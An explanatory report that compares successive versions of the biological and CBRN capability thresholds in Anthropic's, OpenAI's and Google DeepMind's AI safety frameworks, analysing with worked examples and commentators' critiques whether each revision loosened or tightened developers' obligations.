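# Whether revisions of AI biological thresholds loosened or tightened developer obligations

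## What is a biological threshold, and what would count as loosening one?

A safety framework is a published policy that sets out how an AI developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organization that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023.

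Nine of those twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added protections. A biological threshold is a capability threshold for biological weapons. Many frameworks include chemical weapons in the same threshold, and some also include radiological and nuclear weapons (together abbreviated CBRN). Anthropic and OpenAI each have two such thresholds. The lower one, called the novice threshold here, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons. The upper one covers novel weapons or well-resourced teams.

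Anthropic's first RSP described testing for bioweapons risks as the company's "first area of effort". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the thinking behind these policies in 2023, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a model might stand in for an expert adviser on weapons production, and so greatly increase the number of people able to produce and use such weapons. On this view, the scarcity of experts is a protection that a sufficiently capable chatbot would remove.

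OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons under these criteria and puts nuclear and radiological risks on a separate research list of dangers that do not yet meet them.

### The if-then commitment

In a framework, a developer makes a conditional promise: if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only where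 terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Both duties exist because refusals are easy to undo. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that make it break its own rules. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training altogether, so even a model that resists every jailbreak is dangerous if its weights are stolen.

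Conditional promises were appealing partly for political reasons. People who expected dangerous models within a year could sign the same promise as people who thought such models would never arrive, because the second group thought it would require little of them beyond some testing. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. What has happened to that pause commitment since then is contested.

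It is hard to determine whether a model has capability X. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give talented people with no relevant expertise some time, money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Developers can instead run laboratory studies with harmless stand-ins for the pathogen, which are slow and expensive, or much cheaper tests in which the model answers questions about biology. Because the question tests are deliberately easier than the real task, a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which developers introduce the protections once tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

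### Five parts of an obligation

A developer can change one part of a biological threshold commitment without changing the rest. Five parts matter when judging a revision: the level that triggers the obligation, the evidence the developer uses to decide whether a model has reached it, the safeguards that follow, the exceptions, and how outsiders can check or enforce any of it.

The sentence that commentators quote sets the level. It usually specifies a kind of attacker, a kind of weapon, an amount of help, and a baseline, meaning the tools the attacker would have had anyway. Changing any of these changes the level.

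A change in the evidence a developer must produce can change its obligation even if the wording of the threshold stays the same. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The same revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the removal of the buffer to immature science, because nobody could say with confidence how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that its tests in one domain had never been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The revision therefore required a more thorough argument but removed a number that outsiders could have held the company to.

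Safeguards divide into measures against misuse of a deployed model and measures against theft of its weights. Anthropic's safeguards for the novice threshold are called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state had compromised; the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft is. That may well be right, but the change still loosened the safeguards while leaving the trigger where it was. A safeguard requirement can also be weak because it doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be that the measures work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique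 of the 2025 revision, calls the new structure more sensible than the old but concludes that, without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Exceptions release a developer from a duty that would otherwise apply. The best known is the competitor clause. OpenAI's version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risk landscape has changed and says publicly that it is making an adjustment.

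Some revisions change only how a developer's commitments are checked and enforced. If a company's executives decide both whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, an outsider may have no way to show that they broke those commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that sits alongside the company's board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of that framework, credits it with a higher security standard but objects that it still depends on internal judgment, with little external accountability. California law now also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

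### A designation is a decision

A developer's obligations begin when it designates a model, meaning it decides to treat the model as having reached a threshold. Designation is separate from a finding that the model has the capability. The two can happen weeks apart, or one can happen without the other.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the difference between designating a model on suspicion and waiting for a finding, although the threshold concerned cyberattacks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed the model met the threshold and designated it accordingly. A framework that designates on suspicion would have designated Astra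 25 days earlier. OpenAI did act before the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company had already paused some of its work because of what Astra might be able to do.

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule out that a model has the relevant capability. This is a weaker claim than "this model can help build a bioweapon", though headlines tend to treat the two alike. The absence of a designation can also leave uncertainty. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

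### Which way is tighter?

A revision loosens a developer's obligations if it lets the developer do less or act later, and tightens them if it makes the developer do more or act sooner. Lowering a capability threshold therefore tightens obligations, because weaker models reach it and the developer must apply safeguards earlier.

Lowering a capability threshold makes a company's policy stricter, but readers who learn that a company has "lowered its bar" for bioweapons risk will assume the opposite, because the phrase ordinarily means relaxing a standard. That assumption is right if the bar is the quality of the safeguards. If the bar is the amount of evidence required, the phrase is ambiguous, since demanding less proof before designating a model tightens the policy and demanding less proof before clearing one loosens it. Applying the words "tighten" and "loosen" to one part of the policy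 at a time avoids this confusion.

A revision can loosen obligations by changing when a threshold triggers, yet tighten them by changing what it then requires, or the reverse. Suppose a developer builds ten models in succession, each better at biology than the last. Framework A triggers at the eighth model and forbids release. Framework B triggers at the fifth and asks for safeguards that management judges adequate.

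| Models | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No duty | No duty |
| 5 to 7 | No duty | Release with safeguards that management judges adequate |
| 8 to 10 | No release | Release with safeguards that management judges adequate |

B is stricter than A for models 5 to 7 but looser for models 8 to 10. A developer that replaced A with B could truthfully say that it had lowered its threshold by three models, but a critic could also truthfully say that it had abandoned its ban.

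Which framework leaves the world safer depends on quantities that neither framework specifies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models 1 to 4 are harmless, that releasing model 5 without safeguards causes one unit of expected harm, and that the harm doubles with each later model: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Framework A allows models 5, 6 and 7 to be released without safeguards, for a total of 7 units. Framework B allows all six to be released with safeguards; without them, the total would be 63 units. If the safeguards leave a fraction *q* of the harm in place, B's total is 63*q*, which is lower than A's only when *q* is below 7/63, or one ninth. The safeguards that management judges "adequate" would therefore have to prevent about 89% of the harm for B to be safer. If every model from the fifth onward were equally dangerous, preventing just over half would be enough.

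The totals also depend on the other parts of the obligation. If the tests run one model late, A catches the ninth model and B the sixth. A's total then rises from 7 units to 15, because the extra model released is a dangerous one. B's total rises only from 6.3 to 7.2, because its safeguards stop nine tenths of the harm. Suppose instead that the tests are accurate, but A has a competitor clause that lifts the ban once a rival has released something comparable. If a rival does, models 8 to 10 are released too, adding 56 units and leaving A with no protection.

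### The versions

The parts change separately and often, so a judgment about "the RSP" or "the Preparedness Framework" means little without a version number. This report takes the dates of RSP versions from Anthropic's changelog, OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), and Google DeepMind's from the version list in *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

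| Developer | Version | Date | Main point for biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Affirmative case replaces preset tests; less prescriptive safeguards |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop |
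| Anthropic | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Full rewrite; separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Mostly clarifications, chiefly about AI research |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | New rules on the scope and redaction of risk reports |
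| OpenAI | Beta | December 18, 2023 | Four risk levels, from low to critical |
| OpenAI | 2 | April 15, 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical; competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Thresholds without fixed safeguards for each |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 and 3.0 | February 4 and September 22, 2025 | Version 3.0 sets a level for CBRN "uplift", meaning added help to an attacker |
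| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Higher security standard for misuse risks |

The comparison also includes versions 1.1 and 2 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The framework's text, as METR quoted it in December 2025, focuses on real-world outcomes. These range from people with low or moderate skill having known, medium-impact weapons to a group with extensive resources developing novel agents.

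As of early December 2026, Anthropic and DeepMind appear not to have officially replaced versions 3.4 and 3.1 of their frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels described there. No replacement has appeared, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. The company rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported, so version 2's rules for that level now apply.

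## Did the new definitions make the thresholds easier or harder to reach?

A new definition makes a threshold easier to reach if a less capable model now qualifies. Checking hypothetical models against the old and new texts is more reliable than judging by how strict the wording sounds, because companies usually change several things at once, and a phrase that sounds stricter may cover fewer models. If every model that meets the new text also met the old one, but some that met the old one no longer qualify, the threshold has become harder to reach. More often, each text covers some models that the other misses. Whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach then depends on which of those models developers are likely to build first.

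By this test, the rewordings mostly raised Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds or changed them without clearly raising or lowering them, with two clear exceptions. Both companies began to measure a model's help against the tools available in a fixed past year, which stops a threshold from rising as ordinary tools improve. And in March 2025 Anthropic added its first upper biological threshold.

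### Anthropic's novice threshold

In its first RSP, Anthropic placed a model at ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" by spreading capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic expected the danger to come first from non-state attackers, which included terrorist and hacker groups but not the ten or so groups with the resources of a state.

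Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this with the ability to give significant help to people with "basic STEM backgrounds" who want to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start.

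The 2024 revision raised the threshold for models that help trained people but are little use to beginners. Suppose such a model lets a terrorist cell with a trained microbiologist finish in months a job that would have taken years. It would have met the 2023 definition because it lowers an attacker's costs and adds to the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't meet the 2024 definition because the microbiologist has much more than a basic background.

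A model that can guide a chemistry graduate through a gas attack likely to kill thirty people falls far short of the 2023 definition, which required a catastrophe. The 2024 definition has no minimum number of deaths, so on its wording alone the revision lowered the threshold for models like this one. But the wording may not decide such a case. In a footnote, Anthropic said that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that it kept a confidential list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, but outsiders can't tell whether the list includes the ability to help with a small gas attack.

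Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI companies' safety practices, thought Anthropic's new policy had "not really" weakened the biological threshold, "except maybe the new threshold excludes risk from moderately sophisticated nonstate actors". He was replying, in the discussion below *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), to a member of SaferAI, a group that rates safety frameworks, who had complained that the policy was weaker and vaguer. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic had made its threshold for AI research much higher.

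His exception is the cell with the microbiologist. It matters most if models become useful to trained people well before they become useful to beginners. That seems likely, since a trained person knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. In that case, the 2024 definition triggers later than the 2023 one for an important group of attackers. If the same generation of models starts helping both experts and beginners, the exclusion makes almost no difference.

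Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) revised the novice threshold again. The threshold still concerns a beginner with an undergraduate degree, but the weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so the gas attack that killed thirty would no longer count. The model must also help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. Version 2.0 used that phrase in its summary table but "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in its detailed appendix. Under a literal reading, a model that helped only with production met the appendix's definition but not the summary's, so version 3.0 kept the wording that fewer models satisfy.

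Both changes make the novice threshold somewhat harder to reach. Their practical effect is probably small for now, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both of Anthropic's thresholds, ten months after OpenAI had moved them to its research list. A model dangerous only in those fields would therefore no longer reach either company's CBRN-derived thresholds.

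### A baseline that stays in the past

In 2023 Anthropic measured the risk a model added relative to "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks, and it allowed that baseline to change. If dangerous information became more widely available or biological defenses improved, a model could drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2. But to avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

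Version 2.0 fixed the comparison at 2023. OpenAI made a similar change. The beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* rated a model Low if it was about as useful as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which described tests of GPT-4, likewise adopted the principle that risk should be measured as "improvement over existing resources". Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses a baseline of unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared.

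The effect is easy to write down. Let *M* be what an attacker can achieve with the model, *B* what the same attacker can achieve with the baseline tools, and *d* the amount of extra help that counts as significant. A model reaches the threshold when

*M* − *B* ≥ *d*, or equivalently *M* ≥ *B* + *d*.

If the baseline *B* stays at its 2021 value, the ability a model needs to reach the threshold never changes. But if *B* rises as ordinary tools improve, the required ability rises every year without anyone editing the framework.

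Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, and that a developer considers 20 more successes significant help. Three models are released one after another, and each becomes an ordinary tool before the next is released.

| | Novices who succeed | Gain over the tools of the day | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
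| Model 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

No model reaches the threshold when compared with the tools available at the time, even though the number of novices who succeed has quadrupled. Model 2 does reach it when compared with 2021 tools. A developer that measures only the increase over the latest tools therefore misses the total increase in risk. Anthropic gave much the same reason for fixing its own baseline, saying it wanted to understand how much risk "the current generations of frontier models are creating".

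The drawback is that a model can qualify without adding anything new. Suppose a fourth developer released a model and 35 novices succeeded using it. That would be fewer than with Model 3, which anyone could already use, but 25 more than with 2021 tools. Some people will think it pointless to put expensive safeguards on such a model. OpenAI can address this objection when it sets the safeguards, because its competitor clause allows it to take rivals' models into account at that stage. Those models don't enter the baseline it uses to decide whether a model is High.

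A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against as it ages. Anthropic conceded as early as 2024 that the comparison was "hard to make in practice". If experimenters let the control group use today's internet, where search engines have chatbots built in, they are measuring the model against a moving baseline, even if the framework specifies a fixed one, and will underestimate how much the model helps. Restricting the control group to old tools solves that problem, but experimenters then have to reconstruct what was available in 2021.

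The baseline year also matters a little. Anthropic's current upper threshold measures a model's help against a world with the best AI models of 2023, which had already improved on the tools of 2021. OpenAI's 2021 baseline would therefore credit the same model with slightly more help. Since version 3.0, the definition of Anthropic's novice threshold has not included a date or the assumptions about funding and a year of work. Anthropic may well still measure against 2023, but the definition would also allow the baseline to change over time.

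### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

If only the baseline had changed, the thresholds in OpenAI's version 2 would be easier to reach than those in the beta, and the difference would grow each year. The other changes make them harder to reach.

Under the beta, a model reached High if it enabled "an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or if it gave enough help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Version 2 keeps only the second criterion and limits it to "known biological or chemical threats". Helping an expert develop a new threat now counts only at Critical, and the threat must be "highly dangerous". OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention category for pathogens that spread easily and kill many of those infected.

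Sorting some imaginary models under both texts shows what moved:

| What the model can do | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert make a known threat | Medium | Below High |
| Help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat | High | High |
| Help an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat | High | Below High |
| Help a person with no training make a known biological or chemical threat | Critical | High |
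| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |
| Run the whole synthesis of a regulated biological threat without human intervention | Critical | Critical |
| Run the whole synthesis of a regulated chemical threat without human intervention | Critical | High at most |

No model in the table moved up, and four moved down. The loss of the Medium level matters least, because OpenAI already allowed the release of Medium models under the beta. The company removed the level because the level had no operational role in its decisions.

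The removal of new but fairly weak threats from High is a more serious loss. The beta included them because OpenAI considered creating one "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defenses might be weak or nonexistent. In Version 2, High covers capabilities that increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical covers those that create a new kind of threat capable of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability to create a weak new threat meets neither definition, because the threat is not an existing risk and could not cause harm on that scale.

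There is a reasonable case for the change. OpenAI wanted each level to match a specific kind of severe harm, and a threat that can't cause severe harm doesn't obviously warrant the same safeguards as one that can. OpenAI also promises extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, which could provide some of the missing warning. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a demonstrated ability, and an expert's use of a model to produce a weak new agent would have been quite a clear demonstration.

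In 2023, OpenAI rated the ability to help people with no training create CBRN threats as Critical, because letting anyone create them would "maximally extend accessibility". Version 2 has no separate category for this ability. A model that can guide a complete beginner can presumably also guide a biology student, so it would still be High. This puts a model that helps only biology students at the same level as one that helps everybody, even though the second would put known weapons within reach of far more people.

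Beyond the effect of the wording, OpenAI's evaluations may make the thresholds harder to reach for chemical weapons. The company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a model that is unusually strong in chemistry might reach a level later than its abilities warrant.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented these changes as clarifying the capability levels. The levels may be clearer, but fewer kinds of ability now meet them. When the beta came out, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the "Critical thresholds seem too high". His objection applies more strongly to Version 2, which kept the same standard for expert help and removed another route to Critical.

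In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that version 2's definition of High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. If 100,000 people with basic training tried, ten would succeed under the first reading and all of them under the second. Models could reach the threshold under the first reading several generations before they reached it under the second, and OpenAI could switch between the readings without changing the definition's wording.

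Because of this ambiguity, even the row of the table that looks unchanged may have changed. The beta describes a model that enables "anyone with basic training" to create a threat, which taken literally means everyone with that training. Version 2 refers to "novice" actors and "enables them", which could mean only some novices. If OpenAI's evaluators now treat a model as meeting the threshold when it enables only some novices, the threshold is lower than before. Stein-Perlman was only moderately worried about the thresholds, and more about cyberattacks than biology. He expected misuse to appear first on a small scale, while a company could still withdraw a model it offered through its own servers. But with a transmissible pathogen, one success in ten thousand attempts might be enough to cause large-scale harm.

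### Anthropic's upper threshold

Anthropic had no upper biological threshold until 2025. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* offered an early guess, under which the threshold would be reached if AI became the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or if a system released without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic was still working on a definition in version 2.0. Version 2.1 of the policy (2025) defined the threshold, called CBRN-4, as the point where a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

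Version 2.1 changed more than Anthropic's description of it as "minor updates" suggests. It defined the threshold Anthropic owed for this level, which earlier versions had left undefined. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below, so later definitions no longer had that deadline.

Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold twice and now calls it CB-2. The current text, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the definition introduced in version 3.3.

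| | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "moderately resourced state programs" | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example recent PhDs with millions of dollars |
| How much help | Entry-level PhD biologists come to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team" | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, held by perhaps hundreds of specialists |
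| Minimum harm | None in the definition | "far beyond" COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Baseline | None in the definition | None in the definition | The best AI models of 2023 |

Version 3.0 made the threshold easier to reach in some ways and harder in others. It covered teams without state backing, including some of the sophisticated non-state groups that Stein-Perlman feared version 2.0 had left out. "Significantly help" is also a much lower standard than making new PhDs as capable as a world-class weapons team. But the potential harm had to be far greater than that of COVID-19. A model would meet the definition in version 2.1 but not the one in version 3.0 if it could bring a moderately resourced state program up to world-class standard, but only in making weapons whose worst effects would match the pandemic's. A model that gave a private team useful but limited help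 with something much worse than COVID-19 would meet only the version 3.0 definition.

Version 3.3 reversed both changes. Anthropic lowered the minimum harm to the scale of COVID-19 and raised the amount of help the model must provide. To reach the threshold, a model must enable a well-resourced team to carry out the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. The model need not perform every step, but it must supply what the specialist would have supplied.

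Anthropic described the rewrite in two different ways within two days. In the changelog for version 3.3, dated May 26, it wrote that the new version "revises our threshold" to follow the threat of concern more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests and risks published on May 28, calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, reproduces that passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic added that the arguments in past system cards for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

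Mowshowitz rejected the description. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) he called the new version "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and "another weakening of the RSP". A second commentary, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, also called the change "a revision that raises the bar". Anthropic had decided not to run new evaluations for Opus 4.8, and the commentary argued that the changed threshold was an extra reason to test again. Anthropic had judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Mythos. It discounted the two chemical and biological tests on which Opus 4.8 did better, one on evading the screening of synthesis orders and one on predicting the behavior of RNA.

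Anthropic's point about past arguments doesn't settle the dispute. If an argument that kept a model below the old threshold also keeps it below the new one, the new threshold is at least as hard for that model to reach. Mowshowitz could accept this, since it is also what we would expect if the threshold had become harder. For the change to be only a clarification, a model that would have crossed the old threshold must also cross the new one. A model might save an expert-backed team months of laboratory work on a pathogen far worse than COVID-19 but be unable to replace the specialist the team lacks. That model would cross the threshold in version 3.0, because it significantly helps the team, but not the one in version 3.3. Anthropic therefore raised the threshold, at least for models of this kind.

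"Strictly" is slightly too strong, however, because the minimum harm changed. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist only for weapons on the scale of COVID-19 meets the new definition but would not have met the old one. Anthropic's claim about past arguments has an exception for the same reason. An argument that a model could contribute to nothing worse than another COVID-19 was sufficient in April 2026 but isn't now. Models that meet only the new definition may be rare, because one that could replace a top specialist for a COVID-scale pathogen would probably also help significantly with a worse one, and would then have met the old definition too. So Mowshowitz is right about the direction for most models that developers are likely to build.

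Anthropic's best defense is the earlier definition in version 2.1, which already required a model to lift new PhDs to the level of a world-class team. That standard is much closer to replacing a specialist than to "significantly help". If this was the intent all along, version 3.0 was a loose paraphrase and version 3.3 corrected it. The newest definition is even easier to reach than version 2.1's in one respect, because the model has to replace only one specialist, not match an entire state-backed team. But version 3.0's wording of this threshold stood for three months, and during that time outsiders could hold Anthropic only to the looser phrase.

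The remaining disagreement is more about biology than wording. Anthropic's definition treats scarce human expertise as "the primary barrier" to novel weapons. Mowshowitz objects that the lack of a top virologist is only one possible obstacle, and that a team might not need one at all. If Anthropic is right, a model that speeds up everything except the specialist's part still leaves the team stuck, so excluding it from the threshold matters little. If skilled laboratory work, troubleshooting or time hold such teams back just as often, version 3.3 leaves out models that would bring a catastrophe closer.

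## Did the thresholds become too vague to hold a developer to?

If a threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has reached it, or whether the company has broken its promise. Critics have called Anthropic's 2024 revision and Google DeepMind's 2025 revision vague in this way. For biological weapons, the criticism fits DeepMind better. Anthropic's definition became more specific in 2024, although its testing rules became less specific.

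### The complaint against Anthropic

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in October 2024. It graded six companies from 0 to 5 on how they searched their models for flaws, modeled threats and reduced risks. Anthropic came first with 2.2, a "moderate" score, TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing on risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* explained that a company needed more than 4 to count as strong. After Anthropic released version 2.0 of its RSP that month, SaferAI cut the company's score to 1.9.

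Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had replaced defined thresholds and measures with qualitative descriptions. His example was the threshold for autonomous AI. In the first RSP, a model reached it by succeeding at 50% of a set of tasks described in an appendix. In version 2.0, a model had to be able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Papadatos thought the new wording, together with the end of preset tests, would let the company redefine its thresholds as its models improved. He had expected the policy to get more specific with experience.

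Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the same change as "a more flexible and nuanced approach". A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called it "almost maximally flexible", because employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive who had every incentive to release the model.

The example doesn't apply to biology. Version 2.0 described the attacker and set a fixed baseline, which gave outsiders more to check a model against than the first RSP had. The commenter's objection still applies, because it concerns the tests and who judges them.

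Stein-Perlman agreed with Papadatos that the new policy was vaguer, but pointed out in the discussion below *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the old one had few precise thresholds. The 50% figure was the exception, and another passage suggested that the tasks were only examples.

The 50% figure had already caused a dispute. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 on five tasks and treated them as a warning line below the threshold. Stein-Perlman took success on those tasks to be the threshold itself and accused the company of misdescribing its own policy. Another participant reread the documents and concluded that the 50% applied to the whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and that Anthropic had drawn its five from that class. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the accusation.

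The same participant noticed that five tasks are too few for a reliable warning line. A model that can do exactly half of all tasks of this kind will pass two or fewer of a random five half the time. A model that can do 60% of them, well past the threshold, will still do so about 32% of the time. So the most precise threshold in the first RSP had two plausible readings, and its test could easily miss a model that had crossed it.

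### Where Stein-Perlman changed his mind

Stein-Perlman also worried about the ASL-3 standard for security against theft, at first calling the new version "just too vague for me to feel good about". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was "notably less vague on the most important aspects". The old text referred broadly to non-state attackers. The new one listed which groups Anthropic had to stop and which it didn't, and gave more detail on how the company should model threats and check its defenses.

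Greenblatt conceded that the policy still failed what both men called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI is catastrophically dangerous. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even with a doubter in charge of carrying it out. Greenblatt thought this one failed because its guidance on auditing was too imprecise. Anthropic had set itself a similar goal in version 2.0, where it wrote that risk governance should be "exportable".

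Stein-Perlman then added a note to his comment saying "I changed my mind." He still wished companies could promise particular safeguards, but nobody knew which ones would matter most, and committing a company to the wrong ones would waste its effort. He now preferred promises about goals and procedures, though he said strong versions of these need outside auditors.

He was writing about security measures, and the argument only partly applies to capability thresholds. Uncertainty about which test is best is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a much weaker reason to leave open what the test should detect.

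The exchange also covered timing. Anthropic had missed the old three-month deadline by three days in its latest round. It justified the longer interval by saying that the old schedule had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. Under the six-month rule, staff would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. Stein-Perlman objected that a company might check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and check again at seven and a half. He didn't really expect Anthropic to do this, but he complained that he could no longer write "Anthropic has clearly committed to X" when comparing companies. A three-day delay harms nobody, and a rule that catches it may well be a bad rule, but under the new wording outsiders might not be able to identify a two-month delay as a breach.

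### Scoring twelve frameworks

In July 2025 SaferAI replaced its five-point scale with percentage scores on 65 criteria, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to twelve companies. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

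A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a structured one with important gaps. Increasingly complete treatments get 75%, 90% or 100%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial marking for most criteria and a second did it for governance, then two others checked all the marks for consistency. The total is a weighted average.

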